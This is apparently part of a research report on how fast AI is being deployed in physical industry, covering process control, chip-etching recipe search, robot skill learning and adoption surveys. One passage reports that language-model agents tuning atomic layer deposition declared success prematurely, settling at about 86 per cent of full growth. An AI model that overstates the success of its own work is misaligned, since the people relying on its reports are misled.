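| Four lines with day-long batches | 1 day | 7.5 days | 2 years |
| One brewing tank | 1 month | 2.5 years | 250 years |

The times for the simulators and the four lines are slightly too short, because the algorithm can't use the result of one trial to choose another that runs at the same time. With a good simulator, it still hardly matters whether the algorithm needs 30 trials or 3,000, but without one, the number of trials can determine whether the project is possible. The table also leaves out the spoiled product.

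At Yokkaichi the simulator replaced nearly all the physical trials. The case for slow deployment was based on AI needing such trials, which are slow and costly, to acquire a plant's know-how. Even without most of them, the project took 18 months to reach the end of the 35-day run. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, the Yokogawa consultant, told Chemical Processing that a typical deployment takes one to two years. He said the modelling and engineering could go faster, but the company wanted to be sure each system was safe.

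Missing know-how accounts for only part of that time. A fully documented plant might already have an accurate simulator, which would save some months. But its managers would still want to watch the AI's suggestions for a while before letting it move the valves, and its operators might ask to turn it off.

### Engineers against algorithms

Chip makers have a harder version of the same problem. One step in making a chip is to etch deep, narrow holes into a film of silicon dioxide with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The result depends on pressure, temperature, electrical power and the flow of several gases. Engineers call a full set of these values a recipe. Testing a recipe on a real wafer costs more than $1,000, and engineers typically need about a hundred tests to find an acceptable one.

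In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, turned this search into a game. Players created a recipe by choosing values for 11 settings, and a simulator showed them the hole it would produce. To win, they had to meet six requirements at once, including the hole's depth and its width at different points. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000.

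Six engineers with doctorates played. The senior ones spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. The researchers then ran three Bayesian optimisation algorithms 100 times each. These algorithms build a statistical model from the results so far and use it to choose the next recipe. They started with no information about plasma, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers let one of the failed attempts continue, and it reached the target for $739,000.

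The scoring slightly disadvantaged the algorithms because they tested one recipe per batch. Most of their recipes therefore cost $2,000, while an engineer who tested four at a time paid $1,250 for each. That price gap is far too small to explain a sevenfold difference.

Kanarik and colleagues then had the best engineer start the search and an algorithm finish it. The engineer gave the algorithm the results so far and the range in which they expected to find the right value of each setting. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost fell to $52,000. The algorithm usually did worse than the engineer alone if it took over too early, but if it took over too late, the engineer had already spent much of the money on tests that helped it very little.

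The engineers did better at first because they knew roughly where to look. They progressed slowly near the target, probably because they changed only one or two settings at a time in 95 per cent of their recipes. This works poorly when correcting the hole's width spoils its depth. The algorithms changed many settings at once. Like the operators in Yokkaichi with their two valves, the engineers knew a lot about the process but could handle only a small part of it at a time.

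The engineer gave the algorithm a low and a high value for each setting and didn't have to explain anything. A random recipe within these ranges was very roughly 90 times as likely to meet the target as one from the full range, so a small table held some of what the engineer had learned in more than seven years. But the table was useful only for this kind of hole, and a new process would need an engineer to start the search again.

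A chip maker can't have an algorithm find a recipe in a simulator and then use it unchanged in the factory. To estimate how often a random recipe would succeed, the Lam researchers simulated 35,000 of them. Testing those on real wafers would have cost at least $35 million. But they had adjusted their simulator only until it showed the same trends as real experiments, not necessarily the same numbers. That may be good enough for a distillation column, where the AI can measure the effect of each move and correct it. A hole that comes out too wide ruins the wafer, so the AI can't correct it afterwards.

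### What has followed in chip factories

The algorithms of 2023 are no longer a good guide to what AI can do. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method that found an acceptable etching recipe in five tries. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lam, compare this with the 84 tries that a senior engineer needed in the earlier game. The comparison is too generous to the software because the five tries exclude the examples it trained on beforehand, which were artificial. The recipe also used more than twice as much of one gas as the senior engineers' range allowed. The recipe may be a discovery that engineers would have missed, or it may work only on artificial data.

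Language models have another advantage over the algorithms in the game: their training data includes text about the physics. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one very thin layer at a time. The agents had to work out how long to expose the surface to each of two chemicals, with no earlier data on the process. They needed between about 5 and 26 tests on average, and reported success in nearly every run.

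Some of those successes were premature. When GPT-5 began with exposures far too short for a slow process, it settled on times that gave only 86 per cent of the full growth on average. Results also varied a good deal between runs. Tuning two settings on a simulated machine is much easier than tuning 11 on an etcher, but the agents started sensibly without an engineer, which was the part of the job the 2023 algorithms did worst.

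Language models are less reliable when they plan a series of steps. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) warns that they propose steps that a factory's machines can't carry out, or sequences that would overheat or contaminate the wafer. It recommends combining the models with software that enforces the physical limits, much as MillBill does for machining. *VPEvolve* (2026) takes a similar approach to lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto wafers. Engineers write new correction rules when they see a pattern come out wrong. The system gives a language model the process manuals, tools for examining the faulty pattern, and ten runs of commercial software to test its corrections.

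AI is also tuning etching machines in production. *AI驱动Run-to-Run智能工艺优化，赋能先进半导体装备提质增效* (2026), a guide from Shanghai's industry commission (上海经信委), describes a system from AMEC, a Chinese maker of these machines. An etcher's behaviour drifts as its parts age, and engineers used to retune it from experience. AMEC's software builds a virtual model of the process from physics, past recipes and wafer measurements. Reinforcement learning searches this model for better settings, which the real machine then uses. The software uses the results to correct both the model and the settings for the next batch.

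According to the guide, the system is used in volume production on dozens of lines, etching has become over 50 per cent more uniform on average, and 30 to 50 per cent fewer wafers need rework because of poor control. Finding new settings now takes seconds instead of weeks or months, though this presumably excludes the time spent collecting data and building the model. The figures seem to come from AMEC, and the commission published them to encourage other manufacturers to use AI.

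Dozens of lines is still far more than one column in Yokkaichi. Von Hippel's work would lead us to expect this, since AMEC can apply what it learns to many similar machines, while a simulator of the Yokkaichi column has limited use elsewhere.

Samsung has started to collect knowledge that is spread across several companies. TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) reports that Samsung has built a platform for sharing live process data with the suppliers of its machines and parts. Combining the suppliers' knowledge of their machines with Samsung's knowledge of what happened to the wafers may let them diagnose faults that neither could alone. Samsung eventually wants a chip factory with no people in it. TechNews presents this as a way to reduce striking unions' leverage over the company, which gives staff a reason not to share what they know.

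Unmanned factories are still only planned. *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* (Uko, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the three memory-chip makers were working on common standards so that robots from different manufacturers could use the same chargers. Knowing more about etching wouldn't solve this equipment problem.

### Control rooms that run themselves

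Yokogawa's algorithm is now also used outside Yokkaichi, at a different company and for a different process. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several cooperating AI agents now directly control the removal of acidic gases at Fadhili, an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator of the plant and introduced them in three phases. In the first results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent less electricity. The companies were still evaluating the system when they published these figures.

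Other suppliers sell closed-loop AI. *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026) describes three cases from refining and chemicals, including work on the kinds of unit that earn a refinery much of its money. Tan works for Imubit, which sells the software.

All these systems control particular pieces of equipment, whereas an autonomous control room would have to deal with whatever goes wrong across a plant. In June 2026 Honeywell, an American supplier of industrial controls, introduced Experion Cognition, whose AI agents detect abnormal situations early and either recommend a response or carry it out. Honeywell says the system can help less experienced operators run a plant with the knowledge of a veteran.

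Honeywell has demonstrated Experion Cognition at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, but the system is still a pilot. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes the installation as a live proof of concept and the gain in efficiency as potential, although it also quotes a Honeywell executive saying that the system "brings autonomous control rooms into production". Borouge plans further demonstrations and will then assess whether to use the system more widely.

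Better chatbots don't directly improve these systems. The AI that runs the column in Yokkaichi is a small specialised program, not a language model. In Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, Gopalakrishnan says plants can use generative AI for analysis and recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control". Language models could still speed up deployment by helping engineers build simulators, which is mostly a matter of reading documents and writing code.

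### Where a simulator is hard to build

The distillation column in Yokkaichi suited this approach very well. Its sensors measured the variables that mattered and soon showed the effect of each change the AI made. Engineers have long understood the physics of distillation. The operators could switch the AI off if it failed, and the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns worked independently of it. Many other columns and gas-treatment units are similar, as are machines that a supplier sells in large numbers. A reasonable estimate for deploying AI on these is one to two years, and missing know-how accounts for only part of that time.

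Brewing is a harder case because the most important measurement is taste. At Craft Bank, Yokogawa's algorithm used a simulation to work out a temperature schedule that shortened the fermentation of one beer from 336 hours to 240. The brewmaster supplied information about what stresses the yeast, checked the schedule and set the temperatures by hand. The simulation saved months of physical tests, but the AI could not assess the quality of the beer, so the brewmaster judged the aroma and flavour as it fermented.

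Many older plants don't have the sensors an AI would need to learn from. If operators at a detergent factory tune a machine by watching the foam, the plant may first need to install a camera. It then has to collect enough data, which can take a long time if conditions change slowly. A new set of sensors in Yokkaichi would have needed a year to record both a summer and a winter.

A completely new process has no past data, and engineers may not understand it well enough to simulate it. In such cases, the chip-etching game suggests that people should begin the search and let software finish it. As language models improve, they may take over more of the early search, but somebody will still have to run the first experiments on real equipment.

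Emergencies are difficult for AI to learn to handle even when the process is well understood, because the logs contain few examples and a simulator includes only the failures engineers thought to add. ENEOS Materials dealt with this by limiting what the AI could do and keeping operators who could take over. Those operators now get much less practice, because they no longer adjust the valves every 15 minutes.

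## Robots learning manual skill

The AI in Yokkaichi only has to move two valves, and sensors measure what each move does to the column. A fitter pushing in a stiff connector goes by feel and can't explain much of the technique to a newcomer. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI for robots, compares the problem to teaching the violin. Even an expert's instructions only give the student a starting point for practice. Instructions are less useful to a robot than to a person because they assume basic skills, such as picking up a knife. Robot developers therefore rely on recordings of movement.

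### From demonstration to practice

The leading robot models take in camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and produce movements. Engineers call them vision-language-action models. A record-playback machine tool could only repeat what the machinist had done, but these models respond to what the cameras show, so the shirt can start in any sort of heap. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence trained one of them:

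1. Engineers started with a model that had already learned from images and text.
2. They trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, in which people steered many kinds of robot through many tasks. The model learned to predict the next short series of movements.
3. People demonstrated the particular task, and the engineers trained the model further on those recordings.
4. The robot tried the task by itself. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts took over the controls to correct a mistake.
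5. The engineers trained the model on all the attempts, with labels showing which movements had helped.

To produce the labels, a second model looks at the scene and predicts how many steps the robot still needs. The gain from a series of movements is

*gain = steps predicted before − steps taken − steps predicted after*

Suppose the second model predicts that the task will take 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts only 80. The robot is ten steps ahead of the earlier prediction, so those movements would probably be labelled good. Human corrections are always labelled good. When the robot goes to work, the engineers prompt the model that controls it to produce good movements.

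A robot that only imitates can at best become as good as the people who steered it, whereas practice can make it faster and more reliable than they were. The people who mark its attempts only have to recognise a well-folded shirt, not explain how to fold one, much as the operators in Yokkaichi could recognise a sensible valve setting.

### What the recordings miss

The robot in these experiments had three cameras and measured the positions of its joints and grippers. Such recordings capture where the hands go, in what order, and how they respond to anything visible, but not the pressure of a fitter's thumb or the click of a connector. The model may learn a little about force indirectly, because a gripper that doesn't close as far as it should has probably met resistance.

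The person steering the robot often can't feel the object either. Generalist, another American robotics company, says that people move more slowly and less fluidly by remote control, partly because they get no force feedback. Some of the skill is therefore missing from the demonstration itself. Generalist instead trains its basic model on people who wear cheap recording devices during ordinary activities. They can feel what they handle, so their movements reflect the forces involved even where the device doesn't measure those forces.

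Some newer robots can sense touch. Figure 03, a humanoid robot made by the American company Figure, has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms (Zino, 2026, *BMW Expands Factory Use of Humanoid Robots*). A robot with such hands could at least record when a connector seats, though somebody would still have to collect enough examples for it to learn from.

Rare faults are harder to train for. A person who demonstrates folding a few hundred boxes may never come across one with a torn flap. Practice helps with the mistakes a robot makes often, but a fault that occurs once a month will rarely appear in the data. Generalist reports that its robots sometimes recover in ways nobody showed them. One that had knocked a washer out of position could put it down and pick it up again, or use its other hand. The company also warns that improvised behaviour can be a liability, which seems plausible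 for a robot working beside people.

Robots sometimes fail because of their equipment rather than a lack of skill. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Better recordings of people handling shirts wouldn't have solved this.

### Coffee, boxes and phone cases

Amin and colleagues tested their method on three tasks: making a double espresso on a commercial machine within 200 seconds, assembling and labelling a cardboard box within ten minutes, and folding laundry. After practice, the robots succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, except with the most varied laundry. Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the espresso and the most varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

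The robots practiced assembling boxes in two rounds. In each round, they made 600 attempts alone and 360 in which an expert could step in. They completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round than before it, but about twice as many after the second. Each attempt could last up to ten minutes, so the attempts in a round took at most 160 hours of robot time, or one working week on four robots.

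These trials took weeks at most, which weakens the case that deployment will be slow, although people still had to judge the attempts, correct mistakes and set everything up again. A spoiled cardboard box also costs very little. Turbine blades are expensive, so a robot learning to finish them would have to learn with far fewer failures.

Generalist announced faster and more reliable results in April 2026 with a model called GEN-1. It compared GEN-1 with its model of five months earlier, GEN-0, and with a version that had no general training before it learned the task:

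| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task, on top of half a million hours of general recordings. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. Generalist also showed it folding 200 boxes in a row and sorting car parts into kits for over an hour without human intervention.

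The company ran these tests itself, on tasks it chose, and says some other tasks it tried didn't reach 99 per cent. The run of 200 boxes without a failure is also limited evidence, because a robot that failed 1.5 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of achieving it. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 successes in a row.

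The Robot Olympics is a useful check because an outsider, Benjie Holson, proposed the tasks, which included using a key, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most of them, and its robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average. The company hadn't used practice to improve reliability, so the robots could probably have done better. Still, 52 per cent is a fairer guide than 99 per cent to how well a robot will do an unfamiliar job soon after being given it.

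### Whether one skill shortens the next

If a robot had to learn every task from scratch, this route would be far too slow for a factory with hundreds of jobs. Strong evidence shows that earlier learning helps. For the Robot Olympics, Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision-language model with no previous training on robot data, and it failed at every task. Generalist had earlier found that models with more general training did better at new tasks after 5.6 hours of practice data (*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*).

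Robots also need less data than before to learn a new task. According to the technology site tbreak, Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time on ten short tasks such as opening jars, and 83 per cent after brief training on five minutes of data.

Skills can also move between robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose laundry-folding data came mostly from small, light arms. The model then folded shirts with a pair of much larger and heavier industrial arms, for which it had no folding data, and succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten highly experienced operators, who were also new to folding shirts with those arms, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time by remote control. People had tilted the small robot's gripper to pin down the cloth, but the model gripped from straight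 above with the large robot, which suited its arms better.

The comparison favors the robot, since a person using their own hands would hardly ever fail to fold a shirt. But Ai and colleagues point out that it has a practical use for factories, because a company could collect demonstrations on cheap, light robots that are easy to steer, then transfer the skill to industrial arms.

Performance still drops on unfamiliar work. The model often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues add that with so much training data, they can't always tell whether a task is new. Figure's robots showed a similar limit in unfamiliar homes, where they completed 56 per cent of household trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without the company's recordings of people (Salvador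 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

A robot that succeeds 70 per cent of the time is too unreliable for an assembly line, but it is good enough to start practising. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), practice raised success on four tasks from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 attempts. Engineers can also concentrate practice on the difficult part of a task. *RL Token* (2026) describes a robot driving a small screw, which requires aligning the screwdriver to within a fraction of a millimetre. The general model could already handle most of the job, so the robot practised only the few moments that needed the most precision.

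This is much better transfer between tasks than Egelman and colleagues found between products at the component maker they studied. The difference is probably because knowing how cloth gives way, or how to recover from a poor grip, is useful almost anywhere, while knowing the right pressure for one press in one plant isn't.

General training still includes little factory work. *PACER* (2026), which concerns robots that take products apart, notes that developers train most general robot models on everyday tabletop tasks. Data from the workplace itself also helps. When Physical Intelligence added data from the laundry-folding company Weave to its model's general training, Weave's staff had to intervene half as often. Variety could make the shortage of factory data easier to fix. Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of their data hurt performance on new tasks much more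 than removing a random fifth. A few hours of data from each of many factories might therefore be more useful than thousands of hours from one.

### A humanoid at BMW

The best-documented factory trial was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. A humanoid called Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. Figure reports in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours during an 11-month deployment.

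The job required three parts every 84 seconds. Figure's totals work out to about 30,000 sets of three in 1,250 hours, or one set every 150 seconds. Much of the difference may be waiting time, because 1,250 hours is roughly six months of ten-hour shifts. But Figure doesn't say how often the robot kept to 84 seconds, or whether it met the targets of more than 99 per cent correct loading and no human interventions during a shift. At full speed, the robot would load about 430 sets in a ten-hour shift, so 99 per cent accuracy would still mean about four incorrect sets.

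In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, boasted of a "fleet" of robots performing complete operations for BMW. But a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until March one robot had only practised outside production hours, and that a single robot was now doing the same limited task on the live line. BMW Group has since called the completed work a pilot.

The most common hardware failure was in the robot's forearm, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, Figure 03, which started work at Spartanburg in 2026. It picks parts out of boxes and arranges them in the order the assembly line needs, which is harder because the parts may have shifted or be partly hidden. Figure calls this a first demonstration in *F.03 Arrives at BMW* and gives no output or error rate. Reporters who watched in June saw slow, stiff movements. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics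 at the plant, told them the robots were "still slower than humans" but advancing fast (The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories*, 2026).

### Other factories and a warehouse

Some Chinese companies seem to be further ahead. The figures below come from the companies. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports those for the three Chinese plants, and Physical Intelligence (2026) reports those for the warehouse, where a company called Ultra runs the robots.

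| Site | Work | Reported result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi car plant | Fitting nuts | 98% success | Working in the plant, extent unclear |
| CATL battery plant, Ningde | Moving and picking materials | Replaced workers, no output given | In production since March 2026 |
| SAIC-GM battery line | Handling battery cells | About 2 seconds per unit | In production since March 2026 |
| Ultra's customer, United States | Packing online orders | 96.4% autonomy over a full shift | Daily use with remote help |

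Xiaomi's robot fails about twice as often as people do, although its success rate is only one percentage point lower. In a second job, sorting covers and folding bins, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

Ultra's robots routinely pack real orders even though they are not yet fully reliable. Staff step in remotely when the model gets stuck. If the 96.4 per cent is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, so one person could look after several robots. Each intervention also becomes training data. This arrangement works better in a warehouse, where a parcel can wait a minute, than on a moving assembly line.

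Most Western and Japanese car makers are still at an earlier stage. In November 2026, Volvo's humanoids in Ghent were learning to place parts in two fixtures, and Volvo planned a wider pilot for the first half of 2027 (Potter, *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers*). BMW Group scheduled a pilot in battery assembly and component manufacturing in Leipzig for summer 2026. Toyota plans to use humanoids in its plants worldwide from 2028 (Youd, 2026, *Toyota to deploy humanoid robots at its global plants from 2028*).

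### Fast laboratories and slow factories

An optimist can argue that the factories are behind the laboratories. Figure 02 finished its work at BMW before GEN-1 existed. In the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the average failure rate on Generalist's three tasks fell from 36 per cent to 1 per cent. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has run a trial service that lets outside users train its latest models on data from their own robots, so a manufacturer no longer has to build a model from scratch. If this progress continues, capturing a manual skill might take days for most jobs, and many plants could do it at the same time.

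A sceptic can reply that nearly all the robots in factories do work that needs very little skill. Most people could learn to move sheet metal or sort parts within a shift or two. Success at those jobs is little evidence that a robot could braze a pipe or fit a bearing, where an experienced worker relies on touch and sound. The robots are also still slow, and speed matters as much as reliability on a line that moves at a fixed pace. Even for simple jobs, a humanoid may be a poor choice. Ben Armstrong of MIT told reporters that tasks such as sorting parts can often be automated much more cheaply in other ways.

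For simple handling, the optimist seems to be right about know-how. Teaching a robot the task takes hours of data and perhaps a few weeks of practice, while Figure needed ten months to get its robot into full use at BMW. The problems the sceptic raises with speed, hardware and cost could still delay these robots for years, and better records of what workers know would do little to solve them. There is too little evidence to judge whether the optimist is also right about skilled work that depends on touch, which Binder's automated economy would need robots to do too. The small-screw task in *RL Token* is about as close as these experiments come to such work, and it is still far from a machinist's job.

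Factories could settle much of this by publishing a few months of ordinary production data. The most useful figures would be failures and human interventions, including remote ones, per thousand cycles, alongside the speed and error rate of workers doing the same job. They could also report how long each new task took to go from first demonstration to routine use. If the tenth task takes a tenth as long as the first, skills are carrying over from one task to the next in factories as they do in laboratories.

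They would also need to record why robots failed. A broken forearm is an equipment problem, but a connector that a robot leaves half seated may be a sign of missing skill. Running the same task with the touch sensors on and then off would help show how much of that skill depends on touch.

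## How far AI has spread in industry and what holds it back

Factories rarely publish how their AI systems perform, so surveys are the best evidence of how widely industry uses AI. These surveys show that manufacturers have adopted AI less than most office-based industries and use it mainly outside production.

In the period ending 3 May 2026, 19.8 per cent of American firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 39.7 per cent in the information sector, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and about 14 per cent in retail. Manufacturing falls in the lower half of sectors in the same survey, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues,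 2026) found that production was among the least common uses of AI in firms, while just over half of the firms with AI used it in sales and marketing.

The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* reports that 10.6 per cent of European Union manufacturers with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, compared with about 13 per cent of firms in all sectors. Only 2.8 per cent used it for production processes, which include predicting breakdowns, checking quality and running autonomous robots, while 4.6 per cent used it to analyse text. About a quarter of pharmaceutical and electronics firms used AI for some purpose, compared with 7 per cent of firms in food processing and 6 per cent in textiles and clothing. Petroleum refining had the highest rate of AI use in production, at 10.7 per cent of firms.

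Those figures are already out of date. Across all sectors, the share of EU firms using AI rose by 6.5 percentage points in a year to 20 per cent in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. In Germany it rose from 26 per cent in 2025 to 37 per cent in 2026, according to the national statistics office Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). If EU manufacturers kept pace with other firms, about 16 per cent of them used AI in 2025 and about 4 per cent used it in production.

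In November 2025 American manufacturers expected their rate of AI use to rise by 5 or 6 percentage points within six months, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Firms' recent predictions of their own AI use have been fairly accurate. In late 2025 just over a fifth of firms across all sectors expected to be using AI within six months, and TechInformed reports that just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

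### Why the surveys disagree

Published rates of AI use range from under 3 per cent to over 40 per cent, mainly because researchers count different things. The Census Bureau used to ask American firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it changed the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the rate jumped.

Survey results also depend on the size of the firms that answer. In the Census survey, 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20 per cent of those with four or fewer. A survey that covers only large companies will therefore find much more AI use, as Deloitte's survey of 600 executives at such companies did. Holmes (2026), in *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, cites Deloitte's result as a sign of how far factories have got with AI, but we can infer little from it about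 the small firms that make up most of manufacturing.

A broad definition can have the same effect. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports on a Eurobarometer survey of small and mid-sized firms. The survey also counted "algorithmic management", meaning digital systems that help managers organise work, with or without AI. Most users described their use as limited and experimental.

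*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a compulsory Census survey of individual plants. The survey listed six functions, such as quality control and maintenance, as well as particular technologies. A plant counted as an AI user if it relied on AI for any of them, so managers were less likely to overlook AI inside software they had bought.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share using AI |
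|---|---|---|---|
| US Census, September 2025 | Firms in all sectors | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| US Census, November 2025 | Firms in all sectors | Any business function | 17.3% |
| US Census, 2021 | Manufacturing plants | Any listed function or technology | 22.8% |
| Eurostat, 2024 | EU manufacturers | Any listed technology | 10.6% |
| Eurostat, 2024 | EU manufacturers | Production processes | 2.8% |
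| Deloitte, 2025 | Executives at large companies | Use across a facility or network | 29% |
| Eurobarometer, 2026 | Small and mid-sized EU firms | AI or algorithmic management | 42% |

Measured AI adoption also depends on whether researchers count firms or workers. Suppose nine workshops employ ten people each, a factory employs 910, and only the factory uses AI. Then 10 per cent of firms use AI, but 91 per cent of workers work for a firm that does. In the Census data for the winter of 2025–26, 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function, but those firms employed 32 per cent of workers, according to the working paper version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Workers used AI for their own tasks in 23 per cent of firms, sometimes when the firm itself had not adopted it. For this reason, the Federal Reserve (2026) tracks AI use with a survey of individuals as well as the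 survey of firms.

Most of these surveys count a manufacturer with one AI camera the same as one whose AI runs the whole plant. Respondents to the 2021 plant survey also reported how much of their production relied on AI, and the average was about 8 per cent. The low figures for production are more informative about the speed of deployment in physical industry than the high figures for any use of AI.

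### Why productivity can fall before it rises

When a firm adopts a technology that forces it to reorganise, productivity often falls at first and rises later. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a plant that makes 100 units a day makes 90 in its first year with AI and 105 after that. It needs two years at the higher rate to make up the lost output, so the investment starts to pay off only after three years, even ignoring the price of the software.

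Some of the fall may exist only in the statistics, because staff who spend months cleaning up data and retraining are building something valuable that statisticians don't count as output. The rest is real, because production suffers while people learn the new system.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found signs of a real loss in American factories. They had data on about 28,500 plants in 2021, and on about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, whose growth they followed until 2021. The AI was mostly software that makes predictions or recognises images, since the data are older than ChatGPT. They estimated how productivity differed when AI use was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the typical gap between a plant and the average:

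| Comparison | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|
| Between similar plants in 2021 | −1.3% |
| Within the same firms, 2012 to 2017 | about −2% |
| Among plants that used AI only because they had the expertise | about −44% |

The last estimate is startling, but it applies to only about 3 per cent of the plants. To avoid comparing well-run plants that chose AI with badly run ones that didn't, McElheran and colleagues used the fact that plants whose managers reported no shortage of AI expertise tended to use more AI. They assumed that this expertise affected output only through AI. The method measures the effect on plants whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise. It leaves out plants that expected large enough gains to hire experts anyway. The plants it covers were much less likely than average to have most of their information in digital form, so they were poorly prepared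 for AI. They lost an estimated profit of about $11 million, roughly what an average plant earned in a year.

Plants more than 25 years old suffered most of the loss. At younger plants, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The loss also seemed smaller at plants that make a few products in a continuous flow, where software has more repetition to learn from.

Older plants that adopted AI also dropped some of their established ways of managing production. Fewer of their shop-floor workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about half of the older plants' loss, though the share is closer to a third if the percentage losses are compounded rather than added. The dropped practices resemble the whiteboards at the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied. Adopting AI may have disrupted the way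 a plant learned from its workers before there was a good replacement.

So know-how probably did matter at these plants, but as something they lost after installing AI, not as a barrier to installing it. Similarly, the owners of early French cotton mills bought the machines and then used them badly.

The later results were better. Among firms that survived to 2021, those that had used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 0.8 per cent more growth in employment and 0.3 per cent more growth in output per worker. Younger firms gained more. McElheran and colleagues can't say when the gains overtake the losses, and they warn that the later figures may be too favourable because they exclude firms that failed, and the survivors may have been stronger to begin with.

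In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) found that AI use was associated with higher output per worker in European data from 2021 to 2025, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. More of the European firms may have got past the early losses, or more productive firms may adopt AI sooner.

An early loss from adopting AI gives owners good reason to wait, especially those with old plants and little cash. Slow adoption is therefore easier to explain without unwritten know-how.

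### Money, old machines and approval

Factories are full of unwritten know-how, but it may have almost no effect on how quickly they adopt AI. Even if the operators of a 30-year-old plant had written down everything they know, the owner would still have to fit sensors, connect them to control software that was never meant to share data, and wait for a shutdown to do the work. Someone would have to convince the insurer and the safety engineers, and someone would have to take the blame if a batch exploded. Head office would then have to believe that the savings would cover all this. In an ordinary plant, where that knowledge is unwritten, engineers could question the operators during these waits without adding any delay.

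The best evidence for this view is that manufacturers have been slow to adopt AI even for tasks that need no process knowledge, such as sorting emails or reading contracts. In 2024 more than 95 per cent of EU manufacturers didn't use AI to analyse text, so something other than tacit knowledge must have held them back.

Cost is an obvious candidate. In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues estimated when it pays to replace people with computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. Two of the researchers' articles on the subject use the phrase "last mile" for the work of adapting a general system to a particular job. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises the study, describes the method:

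1. The researchers went through a US government list of what workers do and picked out 414 tasks that computer vision could take over.
2. They asked people who did those tasks how accurate a system would have to be.
3. They estimated the cost of building and adapting a system that accurate.
4. They compared this with what employers paid people for the same work.

Only tasks accounting for 23 per cent of the pay were worth automating. The article gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. A perfect system could save at most about $14,400 a year (5 × $48,000 × 0.06), far less than the system would cost. An industrial bakery could spread the cost over many more workers, but even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

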